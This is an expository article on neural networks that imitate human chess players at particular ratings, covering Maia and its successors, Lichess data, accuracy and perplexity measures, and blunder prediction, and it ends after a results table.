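# Chess models that imitate players of a given rating, and single players

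## How human chess moves are recorded, rated and predicted

Human move prediction in chess is the task of forecasting which move a person will play in a given position. The older problem is finding the best move, which computers have done better than any human since about 2005. Chess engines, the programs that look for the best move, are poor at predicting what an ordinary player will do. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, instead trained neural networks on online games to predict the next human move. They trained a separate network, named Maia, for each of nine narrow ranges of skill. Other researchers have since built models that adjust to any skill level, to the time left on the clock, or to one particular person. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) note in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* that such models are used in sparring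 partners, coaching tools and systems that detect cheating.

Chess suits the task of imitating human players because its game records are unusually complete. Each move is recorded with the exact position and the player's rating, so researchers can check whether a model imitates one specific kind of player or a blend of many kinds.

### The game record and the ratings

Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free, open-source chess site. Lichess publishes its rated games every month, and by June 2026 the collection held 7,949,495,674 games of standard chess played since January 2013. Each game is a short text file with a header that lists the players, their ratings, the time control and the result, followed by the moves. Since April 2017 the files also record each player's clock to the second. About 6% of games include evaluations by Stockfish, a very strong open-source engine. These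 evaluations show how far ahead or behind White is, measured in pawns.

The sample game on the download page shows how good a player usually is, how bad a particular move was and how little time remained. White, rated 2100, is playing a 2000-rated opponent. At move 13 the position is almost level (−0.12) and White has 11 seconds left. White uses nine of them on a pawn move that drops the evaluation to −4.14, as bad as being four pawns down, and loses on time a move later.

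A rating is a number that estimates a player's skill from results against other players. It rises after a win, by more if the opponent had a much higher rating, and falls after a loss. Lichess uses the Glicko-2 system, a descendant of the Elo system, though the files still label the ratings "Elo". Only differences between ratings are meaningful. According to *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a player who outrates an opponent by 200 points should win about 75% of the time. The Elo formula gives nearly the same result. Counting a draw as half a win, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in rating, and this comes to 0.76 when *d* is 200.

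In 2020 the mean Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable, so a Lichess 1500 is not the same as a 1500 in a national federation. Ratings for different speeds of game are not comparable either, even within Lichess, which rates each player separately at bullet (one minute per player), blitz (three to eight minutes), rapid (eight to fifteen) and classical (longer).

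Researchers often sort games into rating bands, such as 1500 to 1599. A band narrows the range of skill, but players within it can still differ in other ways. One 1500 player may know the openings well and play endings badly, while another with the same rating does the reverse.

Most studies also exclude some moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped the first ten plies of every test game (a ply is one move by one player), because people play memorised openings. They also dropped every move by a player with under 30 seconds left, because those moves can be close to random. In the games that McIlroy-Young and colleagues used, the share of positions common to the training and test sets did not fall below 10% until ply 20, so testing a model on early moves partly measures how well it remembers its training data. Accuracies from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used comparable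 test positions.

### How a network learns a policy

A policy is a model's probability for each legal move in a position. The network receives numbers that encode which piece, if any, is on each of the 64 squares, often for the last several positions as well. It then computes a score for every move that could exist on a chessboard. The networks of McIlroy-Young and colleagues output 1,858 such scores. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) computes the scores by pairing each square a piece might leave with each square it might reach. The program discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

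Training starts with a position and the recorded human move. The untrained network gives that move a probability *p*, which is probably small. The training program computes a loss, −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make *p* larger, and repeats the process over many millions of positions. Most positions after the opening occur only once, so the network cannot rely on memorized moves and has to apply what it learned from similar positions.

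McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took their network design from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's policy aims at the best move. They kept the design and changed the target to the move that a human made next. (A second output, the value, estimates who will win.)

They also removed the search, in which an engine looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Strong engines depend on search, but it made the network less accurate at predicting human moves. Without it, the network chooses something like a first-glance move, the one that looks most natural before anyone has calculated anything.

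### Measuring a prediction

Most papers in the field, including *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), use move-matching accuracy as their main automatic measure. This is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues reported 57.1% for their model Maia-3 on blitz games, excluding opening moves and time scrambles. This was the highest published figure at the time.

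Accuracy is easy to understand and rather coarse. A model that gives the human's move 34%, against 33% for each of two rivals, scores the same hit as a model that gives it 95%. Negative log-likelihood registers the difference. It is the training loss again, averaged over *N* test positions:

NLL = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(human move | position)

A lower number is better. A human move that the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, one given 10% adds 2.30, and one given 1% adds 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the sum sharply. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to this number. A perplexity of 4 matches the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) also reports a simpler figure, expected accuracy, which is the average probability that the model gave to the human's move.

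No model can reach 100% accuracy. Suppose that in some position 60% of players castle and 40% push a pawn. The best possible model predicts castling and is wrong 40% of the time. The same limit applies if a single player castles 60% of the time and pushes the pawn 40% of the time. A model's maximum accuracy is the share of the most common move among all the people and occasions it cannot tell apart, averaged over positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that this limit is especially hard to avoid across skill levels, because players of different strength choose different moves. Players also choose differently as their time runs out. Dziwniel and Lu argue that a model without access to the clock has to learn "a single averaged policy" for calm and hurried play.

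Because of this uncertainty, *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) counts a prediction as correct when the human's move is among the model's top three. The model's accuracy is lowest around ply 50, in the middlegame, where players have the widest choice of plans. Monroe and colleagues remark that even when a network predicts the moves of an engine playing itself, the maximum accuracy is well under 100%, because the engine's play has some randomness and many positions have several best moves.

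The limit on how accurately human moves can be predicted is hard to establish. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found more than a million positions that had each occurred more than ten times, enough to estimate roughly how players' choices divide among the possible moves. Nearly all of these positions came from the beginning or the end of a game. Exact middlegame positions hardly ever recur, so players' choices there can't be counted directly, and it remains an open question how much of the missing 43 points a better model could recover.

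More information, such as a rating or the player's identity, can raise the limit on how accurately a model predicts human moves. Conditioning means giving a model such information so that its predictions change with it.

### What a model learns from players without labels

Suppose now that the training games come from several groups of players and carry no label for the group. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, give the policy that an imitator arrives at with unlimited data:

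π(move | position) = Σᵢ P(group *i* | position) × πᵢ(move | position)

Here πᵢ is the policy of group *i*, and P(group *i* | position) is the probability that a player who faces this position belongs to that group. The result is an average of the groups' policies, weighted by these probabilities.

For any one position, the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the moves in the data. When the data mixes players, those frequencies are a blend of the players' own, so training pushes the model towards the blend. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same property to derive the special case in which every player is equally likely to be the one moving. The paper lists the equal weights as a simplification, and in chess the weights do depend on the position. Beginners are more likely than masters to leave a queen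 hanging on move six, so the blend in such a position leans towards beginners. A model that is also given the earlier moves of the game can infer more about who is playing.

An invented example makes the average concrete. In a certain position there is one sound move and one tempting blunder, a serious mistake. Weak players choose the sound move 45% of the time and the blunder 55%. Strong players choose them 90% and 10% of the time. If the two groups reach the position equally often, a model trained on the pooled games predicts:

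sound move: 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 90% = 67.5%
blunder: 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 10% = 32.5%

The pooled model overestimates the weak players and underestimates the strong ones, so its prediction fits neither group. It is still the best available prediction when the player's group is unknown. Its top choice, the sound move, matches the move played 67.5% of the time. A model given the player's group predicts the blunder for weak players (right 55% of the time) and the sound move for strong ones (right 90%), for an average of 72.5%.

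| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Expected accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no label | 67.5% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Told the group | 72.5% | 66% | 0.51 |

The pooled prediction also depends on the proportion of weak and strong players who reach the position. If three quarters of them are weak, the prediction for the sound move falls to 56.25%, even though neither group has changed how it plays.

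A small change to the numbers shows why one measure is not enough. If the weak players find the sound move 55% of the time instead of 45%, both groups have the same favourite, so both models predict it every time and score 72.5%. The label no longer improves accuracy, but it still lowers the negative log-likelihood from 0.59 to 0.51, because a strong player is still far less likely to blunder than a weak one. A label that adds only a point or so of accuracy in real data may therefore still have changed the model's probabilities a good deal.

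An average of competent policies can also be much worse at the task than any of them. Zhan and colleagues trained two policies to walk across a ten-by-ten grid to a corner, with one penalty point for each step. The two policies averaged about 15 penalty points, and a policy trained to imitate both averaged about 45, compared with 9 for the best possible policy. They designed the pair to make imitation fail, which chess players don't do, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about chess.

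### From a policy to a player

A policy gives a probability for each possible move, and there are two common ways to choose one move from it. Top-move play always takes the most probable move, while sampling draws a move at random according to the probabilities. In the first version of the example, a model set to imitate the weak group blunders every time under top-move play and 55% of the time under sampling. Only sampling reproduces how often the group errs, although the top move is the better guess at what any single player will do. Move-matching accuracy measures how often top-move play would agree with the human, and expected accuracy measures how often sampling would.

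A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability its policy assigns, and as the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. Dziwniel and Lu use a temperature of 1 when they compare their model's mistakes with human ones.

A claim that a model plays like a 1500-rated player, or like a particular person, can mean any of four things. The model may predict human moves, which researchers test by comparing its choices with those humans made in the same positions. It may play at the right strength, which is measured by rating it on the results of whole games. Good prediction does not guarantee the right strength, and Zhang and colleagues built models that were rated higher than every player in their training data. The model may be recognisable as one person,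 so that someone who knows that person's games could identify its moves as theirs. Or it may interact as that person would throughout a game, where its own moves and the opponent's replies can soon lead to positions for which there is no record of the real player's choices. Interaction also includes how long the player thinks and when they resign, which move-prediction tests do not measure.

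## Nine Maia models for nine rating bands

Chess sites have long handicapped strong engines to give weaker players a computer opponent they can beat. They usually limit the engine's search depth, which is how many moves it looks ahead. Lichess offers eight such versions of Stockfish under "Play with the computer". A handicapped engine loses more games, so its results can resemble those of a 1200-rated player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg asked whether its individual moves also resemble that player's. Many chess players suspected they don't, but nobody seems to have measured it before 2020.

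The researchers wanted a family of models, one for each skill level, that would often predict human moves. Each model should be most accurate on players of its own level.

Maia's developers built nine test sets, one for each rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each set came from 10,000 games played in December 2019 between two players in the same band. They removed the first ten plies (five moves by each player) and any moves made with under 30 seconds left, so the scores don't measure play in time trouble. About 500,000 positions remained in each set. (Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* says the first ten moves by each player were removed, but the paper specifies ten plies.) Every program predicted a move for each position in all nine sets, which gave each program a curve of nine accuracies.

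### Weakened engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to each depth from 1 to 15. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and even the depth-1 version matched 1900-rated players best. At depth 15, accuracy was five percentage points higher in the 1900 band than in the 1100 band. The strongest version was the best predictor for almost every group, including weak players, although it plays far better than they do.

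Stockfish's accuracy did not fall steadily as the depth limit tightened. On 1900-rated players it scored 41.1% at depth 15, 39.8% at depth 9 and 35.4% at depth 5, then rose to 39.1% at depth 1. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy, although they differ a good deal in playing strength. So a depth limit changes Stockfish in a way that has little to do with the difference between weak and strong humans. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the team's own account of the project, compares the weakened versions to normal Stockfish with noise added.

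Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, provides another way to vary an engine's strength, because copies of its network from early in training play almost at random and late copies play at superhuman strength. Commentators had also described AlphaZero's style as more human than that of older engines. The researchers tested eight copies, labelled by Leela's internal ratings, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings. The 3200 copy reached 46.0%, more than any version of Stockfish.

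The Leela curves, however, were nearly flat. The 2700 copy matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weaker copies fit weak players slightly better than strong ones, but they predicted everybody badly. The 1000 copy did best on 1100-rated players, matching 26.3% of their moves. Neither way of weakening an engine produced a model of players at a particular level.

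### Training on one band at a time

The researchers collected 12 million games for each Maia's rating band. They split the games from 2017, 2018 and 2019 into blocks of 200,000 and drew 20 blocks from each year. Each network trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 1,024 positions, about 410 million positions in total. The input was the current position and the 12 plies before it.

The networks were small, with six blocks of two layers each. A design with 24 blocks predicted slightly better but needed much more computing power.

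All nine Maias predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela in every band from 1100 to 1900. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 model predicted 1100-rated players, and its highest was 52.9%, when the same model predicted 1900-rated players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) retested three of the released models, each on its own band. The results were in line with the original ones: 51.1% for the 1100 model, 52.4% for the 1500 model and 53.2% for the 1900 model.

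These were the best scores of 2020, but later models such as Maia-3 have scored higher. The comparison between rating bands has held up better, though it takes some care to interpret.

### Two readings of the curves

Each Maia's accuracy rises to a single peak and falls away on both sides. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg published the peaks of five models:

| Model's training band | Band it predicts best | Accuracy there |
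|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

"Each Maia is best at its own level" can mean that a model predicts players near its training band better than it predicts other players, or that it predicts players in that band better than the other models do. Anyone who wants to imitate 1300-rated players needs the second claim to be true, but the peaks in the table are evidence only about the first.

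The two claims can come apart if some players are easier to predict than others. Stronger players probably are. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, each model predicted the kind of player it had learned from, and accuracy still rose by two points from the 1100 band to the 1900 band. A simple formula shows what this does to the peaks. Number the bands in order, and let *m* be the model's band and *p* the players' band. Suppose that accuracy rises by *g* points per band because stronger players are easier to predict, and falls with the square of the distance between model and players:

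accuracy = *a* + *g* × *p* − *c* × (*p* − *m*)²

For a fixed model, the maximum lies at *p* = *m* + *g*/(2*c*), which is above the training band. For fixed players, it lies at *m* = *p*, where the training band matches the players' own. The published figures allow rough estimates of *g* and *c*. A rise of two points over eight bands makes *g* about 0.25. The 1900 model did up to five points worse than the 1100 model on 1100-rated players, which makes *c* about 0.08. Each fixed model's peak should then lie about one and a half bands above its training band.

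The researchers found something close to this. The peak was usually one band above the training band, and two above for the 1500 model. The table stops at 1900, so it could not show an upward shift for the 1900 model. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can peak above its training band without having learned to imitate the wrong players.

The 2020 figures settle the second claim at the two ends of the rating range. For 1100-rated players, the 1100 model predicted over 50% of moves and the 1900 model predicted 46%. For 1900-rated players, the 1900 model predicted 52.9%, and none of the other four models in the table reached that figure in any band.

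Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) also give figures for the middle in *Maia-2*. They tested three Maias on about 107,000 positions from the 2020 test collection, grouping the players by their rating in rapid games. The last column shows the best of three Leela versions in each group.

| Players' rapid rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Best Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | **51.5%** | 50.8% | 48.5% | 40.5% |
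| 1600–1999 | 49.1% | **52.6%** | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| 2000 and above | 45.9% | 50.8% | **53.2%** | 48.7% |

The best model changes with the players' rating, from the 1100 model to the 1500 model to the 1900 model. So the second claim also holds, at least for accuracy and at this coarse resolution. In the middle row, the 1500 model leads by only about a third of a point, which is a small margin on 42,000 positions.

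It is also slightly odd that a model of 1500-rated players wins there, since everyone in that group is rated higher. One possible reason is that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mixed ratings from different game speeds in their bands. Tang and colleagues note that a player rated 1800 at rapid on Lichess is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 at blitz, so a rapid rating of 1700 may correspond to a lower band in the Maias' training data. Another possible reason is that the Maias play somewhat above their training bands, as Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* when they released the bots.

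The results were different when Tang and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, which measures how much probability a model gives to the moves people played (lower is better). On a separate set of positions, the 1900 model had the lowest perplexity for every group of players. For players below 1600, its perplexity was 4.44, compared with 4.98 for the 1500 model and 5.05 for the 1100 model. On this measure, the 1900 model would be a better choice than the 1100 model for estimating the probabilities of a 1300-rated player's moves.

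That shouldn't have happened if each model had learned its own band's frequencies well, and the reason is unclear. The lower Maias may have given very small probabilities to the moves they missed, or the two sets of positions may differ in a way that matters. The 1900 model's perplexity was also higher on players above 2000 (4.86) than on players below 1600, which is some evidence against the idea that strong players are easier to predict.

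A much simpler kind of model gives some independent support for the second claim. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* trained an n-gram model for each of seven skill groups and tested each model on all seven. These models use counts of short move sequences to predict the next move from the previous four plies. Perplexity was broadly lowest when the model and the players belonged to the same group.

They then looked at single games and asked which of the seven models gave the moves the highest probability. Over the first 16 plies, the matching model did so in 31.7% of games, about twice the 14.3% expected from guessing. Over 100 plies, the figure fell to 26.8%. These models have no knowledge of the board and can even predict illegal moves. Since the first 16 plies are mostly opening play, the models may have learned each group's preferred openings more than how each group thinks. The Maia tests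 are less open to this objection because they drop the first ten plies.

### How much depends on skill

The second claim also concerns the kind of mistakes weak players make. Maia Chess describes an alternative the researchers had thought possible, in which all players choose from the same good moves and weak players just add more random blunders. Nobody can predict a random blunder, so the best prediction for an 1100-rated player would be the same good move as for a 1900-rated player. All nine networks would then learn to favour the same moves, and all nine curves would rise with the players' rating, as Stockfish's do.

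The 1100 model is the best at predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, which rules out that view, at least in its pure form. Some of the moves that distinguish weak players are regular enough for a network to learn, and the team concluded that a 1100-rated style exists.

In one example, White can play a tempting pawn move, b6, that attacks the queen. This is a mistake because the queen captures on c5 and White loses most of the advantage. The correct move is to capture on a6 with the pawn, which opens the queenside. The models from 1100 to 1400 predict b6, which White played in the game, and the models from 1500 to 1900 predict the capture. Tang and colleagues found that the nine Maias divide this neatly, switching once from a worse move to the best move as the rating rises, in only about 17% of positions. Neighbouring models can also differ for reasons unrelated to skill, because the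 networks were trained separately.

All the same, the models have more in common than the talk of separate styles suggests. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often each pair of models predicted the same move:

| | Maia 1100 | Maia 1300 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1300 | 79% | | | |
| Maia 1500 | 74% | 79% | | |
| Maia 1700 | 69% | 74% | 78% | |
| Maia 1900 | 65% | not shown | 74% | 77% |

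The 1100 and 1900 models are eight bands apart but still chose the same move in 65% of positions. No Maia agreed that often with any engine; the closest pair, the 1900 model and the strongest Leela, agreed in 63%. Stockfish at depth 1 agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 in only 45% of positions. The published table skips every other band, so models of adjacent bands may agree more often than 79%.

The 1700 and 1900 models also pick the same move far more often than either matches a human's move. A model's top move is a kind of consensus among many players, while the recorded move is one person's choice in one game.

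The 1100 model correctly predicts the moves of 1100-rated players four or five percentage points more often than the 1900 model does. This lead comes entirely from the roughly 35% of positions where the two models disagree. In those positions, the 1100 model is right about 11 to 14 percentage points more often.

The figures from Tang and colleagues allow a similar comparison with engines. For players below 1600, the best Leela version scored 40.5%, the 1900 Maia 48.5% and the 1100 Maia 51.5%. Training on human games of any level therefore added eight points, and choosing a more suitable level added three more. For players rated 2000 and above, the choice of level mattered more. The 1900 Maia scored 53.2%, Leela 48.7% and the 1100 Maia 45.9%, so a model trained on human games from the wrong level can do worse than one trained on no human games.

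### History and search

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also removed or added parts of the design to see how much each contributed, and they report the results for the 1100 and 1900 models. Giving the network the 12 previous plies as well as the current position raised accuracy by about three points. This history may help because a human's next move can depend on the plan behind the last few moves, even though the best move depends almost entirely on the current position.

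Searching ahead with ten rollouts, each a single trip down the tree of possible continuations, lowered the network's accuracy by five to ten points. More rollouts made no further difference.

Jacob and colleagues showed that search need not do this harm. Their search also used the Maia networks, but they adjusted how closely it kept to the human policy. At each step, the program follows the move with the highest value of

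*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*n* + 1)

where *Q* is the average result the search has found for the move so far, *P* is the probability that Maia gives it, *N* is the number of visits to the position and *n* the number of times the search has tried this move. With a large *c*, the search stays near the moves Maia considers human. With a small *c*, it goes wherever the results look best. After 50 rollouts the program predicts the move it has explored most.

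| Model, tested on its own band | No search | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | **51.3%** | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | **52.9%** | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | **54.3%** | 52.4% |

The 1100 model loses almost four points with loose search, similar to the loss found in 2020. Search that stays close to the human policy helps all three models, and it helps more for stronger players. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about two points in the slowest games, though the second estimate is rough because there were few slow games. Both patterns fit the idea that strong players calculate more, especially when they have time.

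So the 2020 result is a good guide for weak players. Without search, a network predicts an 1100-rated player's moves about as well as it does with a little careful search, but for stronger players the search improves the predictions.

### Predicting mistakes

A model of weak players should predict their mistakes as well as their good moves, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the test positions by the quality of the human's move. They had Stockfish evaluate each position at depth 15 and converted the evaluation into a win probability, based on how often players in the Lichess data won from positions with that evaluation. They measured a move's quality by how far its win probability fell below that of the best move.

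Every model predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. In many positions with only one good move, such as recapturing a piece, that move is obvious. Accuracy also rose for all models as the second-best move got worse, and the Maias' lead over Leela stayed roughly constant throughout.

The Maias were also almost always better than Leela at predicting mistakes. Even when a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken for free, a Maia predicted that exact move about 25% of the time. The team suggests that a player could use these predictions to separate predictable mistakes, which are worth working on, from random ones.

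The 25% covers only positions in which the person blundered, so it doesn't show how often the blunders a Maia predicts actually happen. A coach who wanted to warn a player before a move would need to know that. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg came closer to this task by training separate networks to predict from a position whether the next human move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the win probability by at least 10 percentage points.

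The data came from the roughly 10% of Lichess games that had Stockfish evaluations. The researchers trained on games from April 2017 to September 2019 and tested on games from October 2019. As before, they left out the fastest games and moves made in time trouble. Most moves aren't blunders, so a program that always predicted "no blunder" would score well on the raw data. To prevent this, the researchers discarded most of the ordinary moves. The training set had 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so guessing would score 50% on it.

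The models received either the board alone or the board plus the players' ratings, the share of time each player had left and Stockfish's evaluation of the position.

| Type of model | Board only | Board and extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network modelled on AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

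The random forest learned from only 3 million moves, so having less data may explain part of its deficit. Adding the ratings, the clock and the evaluation improved the best network by four points, but the paper does not report how much each contributed, so it is unclear how much knowing the player's level helps. The researchers also tried the Maias themselves on this task, but the specialised networks did far better.

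Even with a score of 71.7% on balanced data, the network would not detect blunders reliably in a real game. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder and the network is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and other moves. In 1,000 moves, it would flag 72 of the 100 blunders and 255 of the 900 other moves, so only about 22% of the moves it flagged would be blunders.

In the last experiment, the networks predicted blunders by a group instead of a single player. For each position that had occurred more than ten times in the data, they predicted whether more than 10% of the people who faced it had blundered. The researchers trained them on 1.07 million positions and tested them on 119,000, again split evenly between the two answers. The simple network scored 69.5%, the network modelled on AlphaZero 75.3% and a deeper version of it 76.9%.

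The group task was easier than predicting one person's next move, and the researchers suggest that pooling many decisions reduces the noise. Some noise remains, because two blunders are enough to change the label of a position that only eleven people reached. The test also includes few middlegame positions, since exact positions seldom recur at that stage.

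## Single models that take the rating as an input

The nine Maia models are separate networks, each trained only on games between players in its own rating band. The 1500 model's training data included no moves by 1300-rated players and no games between a 1500 and a 1900. Much of what the models had to learn, such as how the pieces move and which captures are obvious, is the same at every level, but each network had to learn it separately.

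Tang and colleagues were more concerned that the predictions change erratically from one rating band to the next. They tested the Maias on a puzzle, rated 1500, in which one move gives checkmate. The 1100 model predicted that move, but the 1700 model didn't. People improve more steadily than that. A coaching program that showed a 1500-rated player what an 1800-rated player would do could recommend a worse move only because the two networks were trained separately.

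The main models since 2024 are single networks trained on games from many levels, with both players' ratings as an input. Tang and colleagues built Maia-2 this way. Maia-3 and Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, take the same approach with different designs.

### Measuring coherence

Tang and colleagues call a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step up in rating. They call it transitional if the model predicts a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. They compared the nine Maias with Maia-2 on about 100,000 positions with Stockfish evaluations.

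| Players | Monotonic, nine Maias | Monotonic, Maia-2 | Transitional, nine Maias | Transitional, Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 1.6% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| 1600–1999 | 1.4% | 28.5% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| 2000 and above | 1.1% | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |

The jump from about 1% to 27% looks so large partly because the monotonic test is strict. The nine levels make eight steps, and a position fails if the probability dips even slightly at any of them. If the steps were independent, a model that raised the probability at 56% of steps would pass in about 1% of positions, and one that raised it at 85% of steps would pass in about 27%. By this rough estimate, the separate Maias raise the probability only a little more often than they lower it, while Maia-2 usually raises it.

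The transitional figures improve less, and hardly at all for players above 2000. They are also harder to interpret, because even a perfect model would score well below 100%. A position in which every level finds the best move is coherent but doesn't count as transitional.

Neither measure compares the model with real players at each level. Predictions can change smoothly with rating and still be wrong, and in some positions real players' choices may not change smoothly. For example, a beginner might take a piece because it is free, an intermediate player might suspect a trap and decline, and a master might calculate that taking it is safe. Tang and colleagues allowed for this by building a network that encourages coherence across ratings but doesn't force it.

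When Tang and colleagues raised the rating input on randomly chosen positions from December 2023, the average quality of Maia-2's predicted moves improved smoothly and its blunder rate fell. They also ran a randomised trial on Lichess, in which people who challenged a bot played either an original Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 40.3% of the time against the original and 41.2% against Maia-2, so they didn't seem to mind the change.

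### Maia-2: one vector for each band

Maia-2 still sorts players into eleven rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector of 128 numbers for each band. Tang and colleagues chose bands over the plain rating because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to rating, and because players of similar strength tend to make similar mistakes.

The network first processes the position without any information about the players. Twelve blocks of layers turn the current board into eight grids of 64 numbers, and each grid may respond to some feature of the position. The network then combines the grids through attention, an operation that sets how much each item in a list draws on the others. Each grid gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. For each grid, the network compares its query with every grid's key, turns the results into weights and takes the weighted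 average of the values.

The ratings come in at the queries. If *a* is the vector for the player to move and *o* the vector for the opponent, Maia-2 replaces each query *Q* with

*Q*\* = *Q* + (*a*, *o*)*W*

where (*a*, *o*) is the two vectors joined end to end and *W* is a learned matrix. A different rating changes the queries, which change the weights, so the same eight grids produce different move probabilities for a 1200 and an 1800.

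Tang and colleagues used linear probes to check what information the two stages contain. A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting a fact, such as who is winning, from a network's internal numbers. After the attention stage, the probe predicted Stockfish's evaluation more accurately when the rating input was higher. Simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, could be predicted about equally well at all ratings. This fits the idea that weak players can see the pieces as well as anyone but judge the position badly.

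The training data also changed to include games between players in different rating bands. Tang and colleagues went through the Lichess archive in chunks of 20,000 games and took at most 20 games from each chunk for every combination of ratings, so that common pairings would not dominate the data. This left 169 million rapid games with 9.1 billion positions.

### Allie and Maia-3: a line between weak and strong

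Allie reads a game the way a language model reads text, as a sequence of tokens (units of input), with one token for each of 1,968 possible moves. It starts from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and trains on 91 million blitz games from 2022. It is not shown the board, so it has to work out where the pieces are from the moves. Its top choice was still a legal move in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves.

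Allie takes the players' ratings as two extra tokens at the start of the sequence. It learns two vectors, a "weak" one for 500 and a "strong" one for 3000, and mixes them for any rating in between. A separate token for every rating would have left few games for each, and the encoding would not have shown that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000.

Maia-3 uses the same method with a scale from 0 to 5000. For a rating *k*, the vector is

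*e*(*k*) = γ × *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) × *e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500/5000 = 0.7, so the player's vector is 70% the weak vector and 30% the strong one. Suppose the first of the 128 numbers is 0.2 in the weak vector and −0.8 in the strong one (invented values). The 1500 player's first number is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = −0.10, and a 1600 player's is −0.12. Every 100 rating points move the vector by a fiftieth of the distance between the weak vector and the strong one.

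On Allie's scale, a 1500 rating is a mix of 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. These percentages can't be meaningfully compared with Maia-3's, because each model learns its own end vectors. Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000, so Maia-3 never trains at either end of its wider scale, and its end vectors only define the line on which the vectors for human ratings lie.

Maia-2 gives the same vector to players rated 1500 and 1599, and a separately learned one to a player rated 1600. It also gives the same vector to everyone above 2000, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation. With interpolation, each rating point changes the input slightly, so players rated 2100 and 2700 get different inputs.

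Interpolation is compatible with Tang and colleagues' point that behaviour isn't proportional to rating. Monroe and colleagues accept that their method can represent no more than a single number would. The input changes linearly with rating, but the layers that follow can respond to it nonlinearly, so the step from 700 to 800 can change the predictions a lot while the step from 2300 to 2400 barely changes them.

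Maia-3 represents the position as 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token includes the rating vectors of both players and which piece stood on its square in the current position and the seven before it. The model can therefore use both ratings from the first layer, whereas Maia-2 adds them only after processing the board.

The model also has to relate squares to each other, including squares that are far apart, since a bishop can travel between opposite corners of the board in one move. Maia-3 adds a bias to the attention between each pair of squares. The network computes this bias from the whole position, so it can link a rook's square to the squares along its row and column, and change these links when the position changes. Monroe and colleagues call this Geometric Attention Bias.

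In UniMaia, Siu and Istead leave a trained chess network unchanged and steer it with a text prompt. A separate language model for chess turns the prompt into vectors.

### The scores on shared positions

Allie's developers built a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games of 2022, and Monroe and colleagues reused it for Maia-3. It leaves out moves made in time trouble and the opening moves of each game, which Allie's developers give as the first five and Monroe and colleagues as the first ten. Both may mean ten plies, five by each player.

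| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters (learned numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
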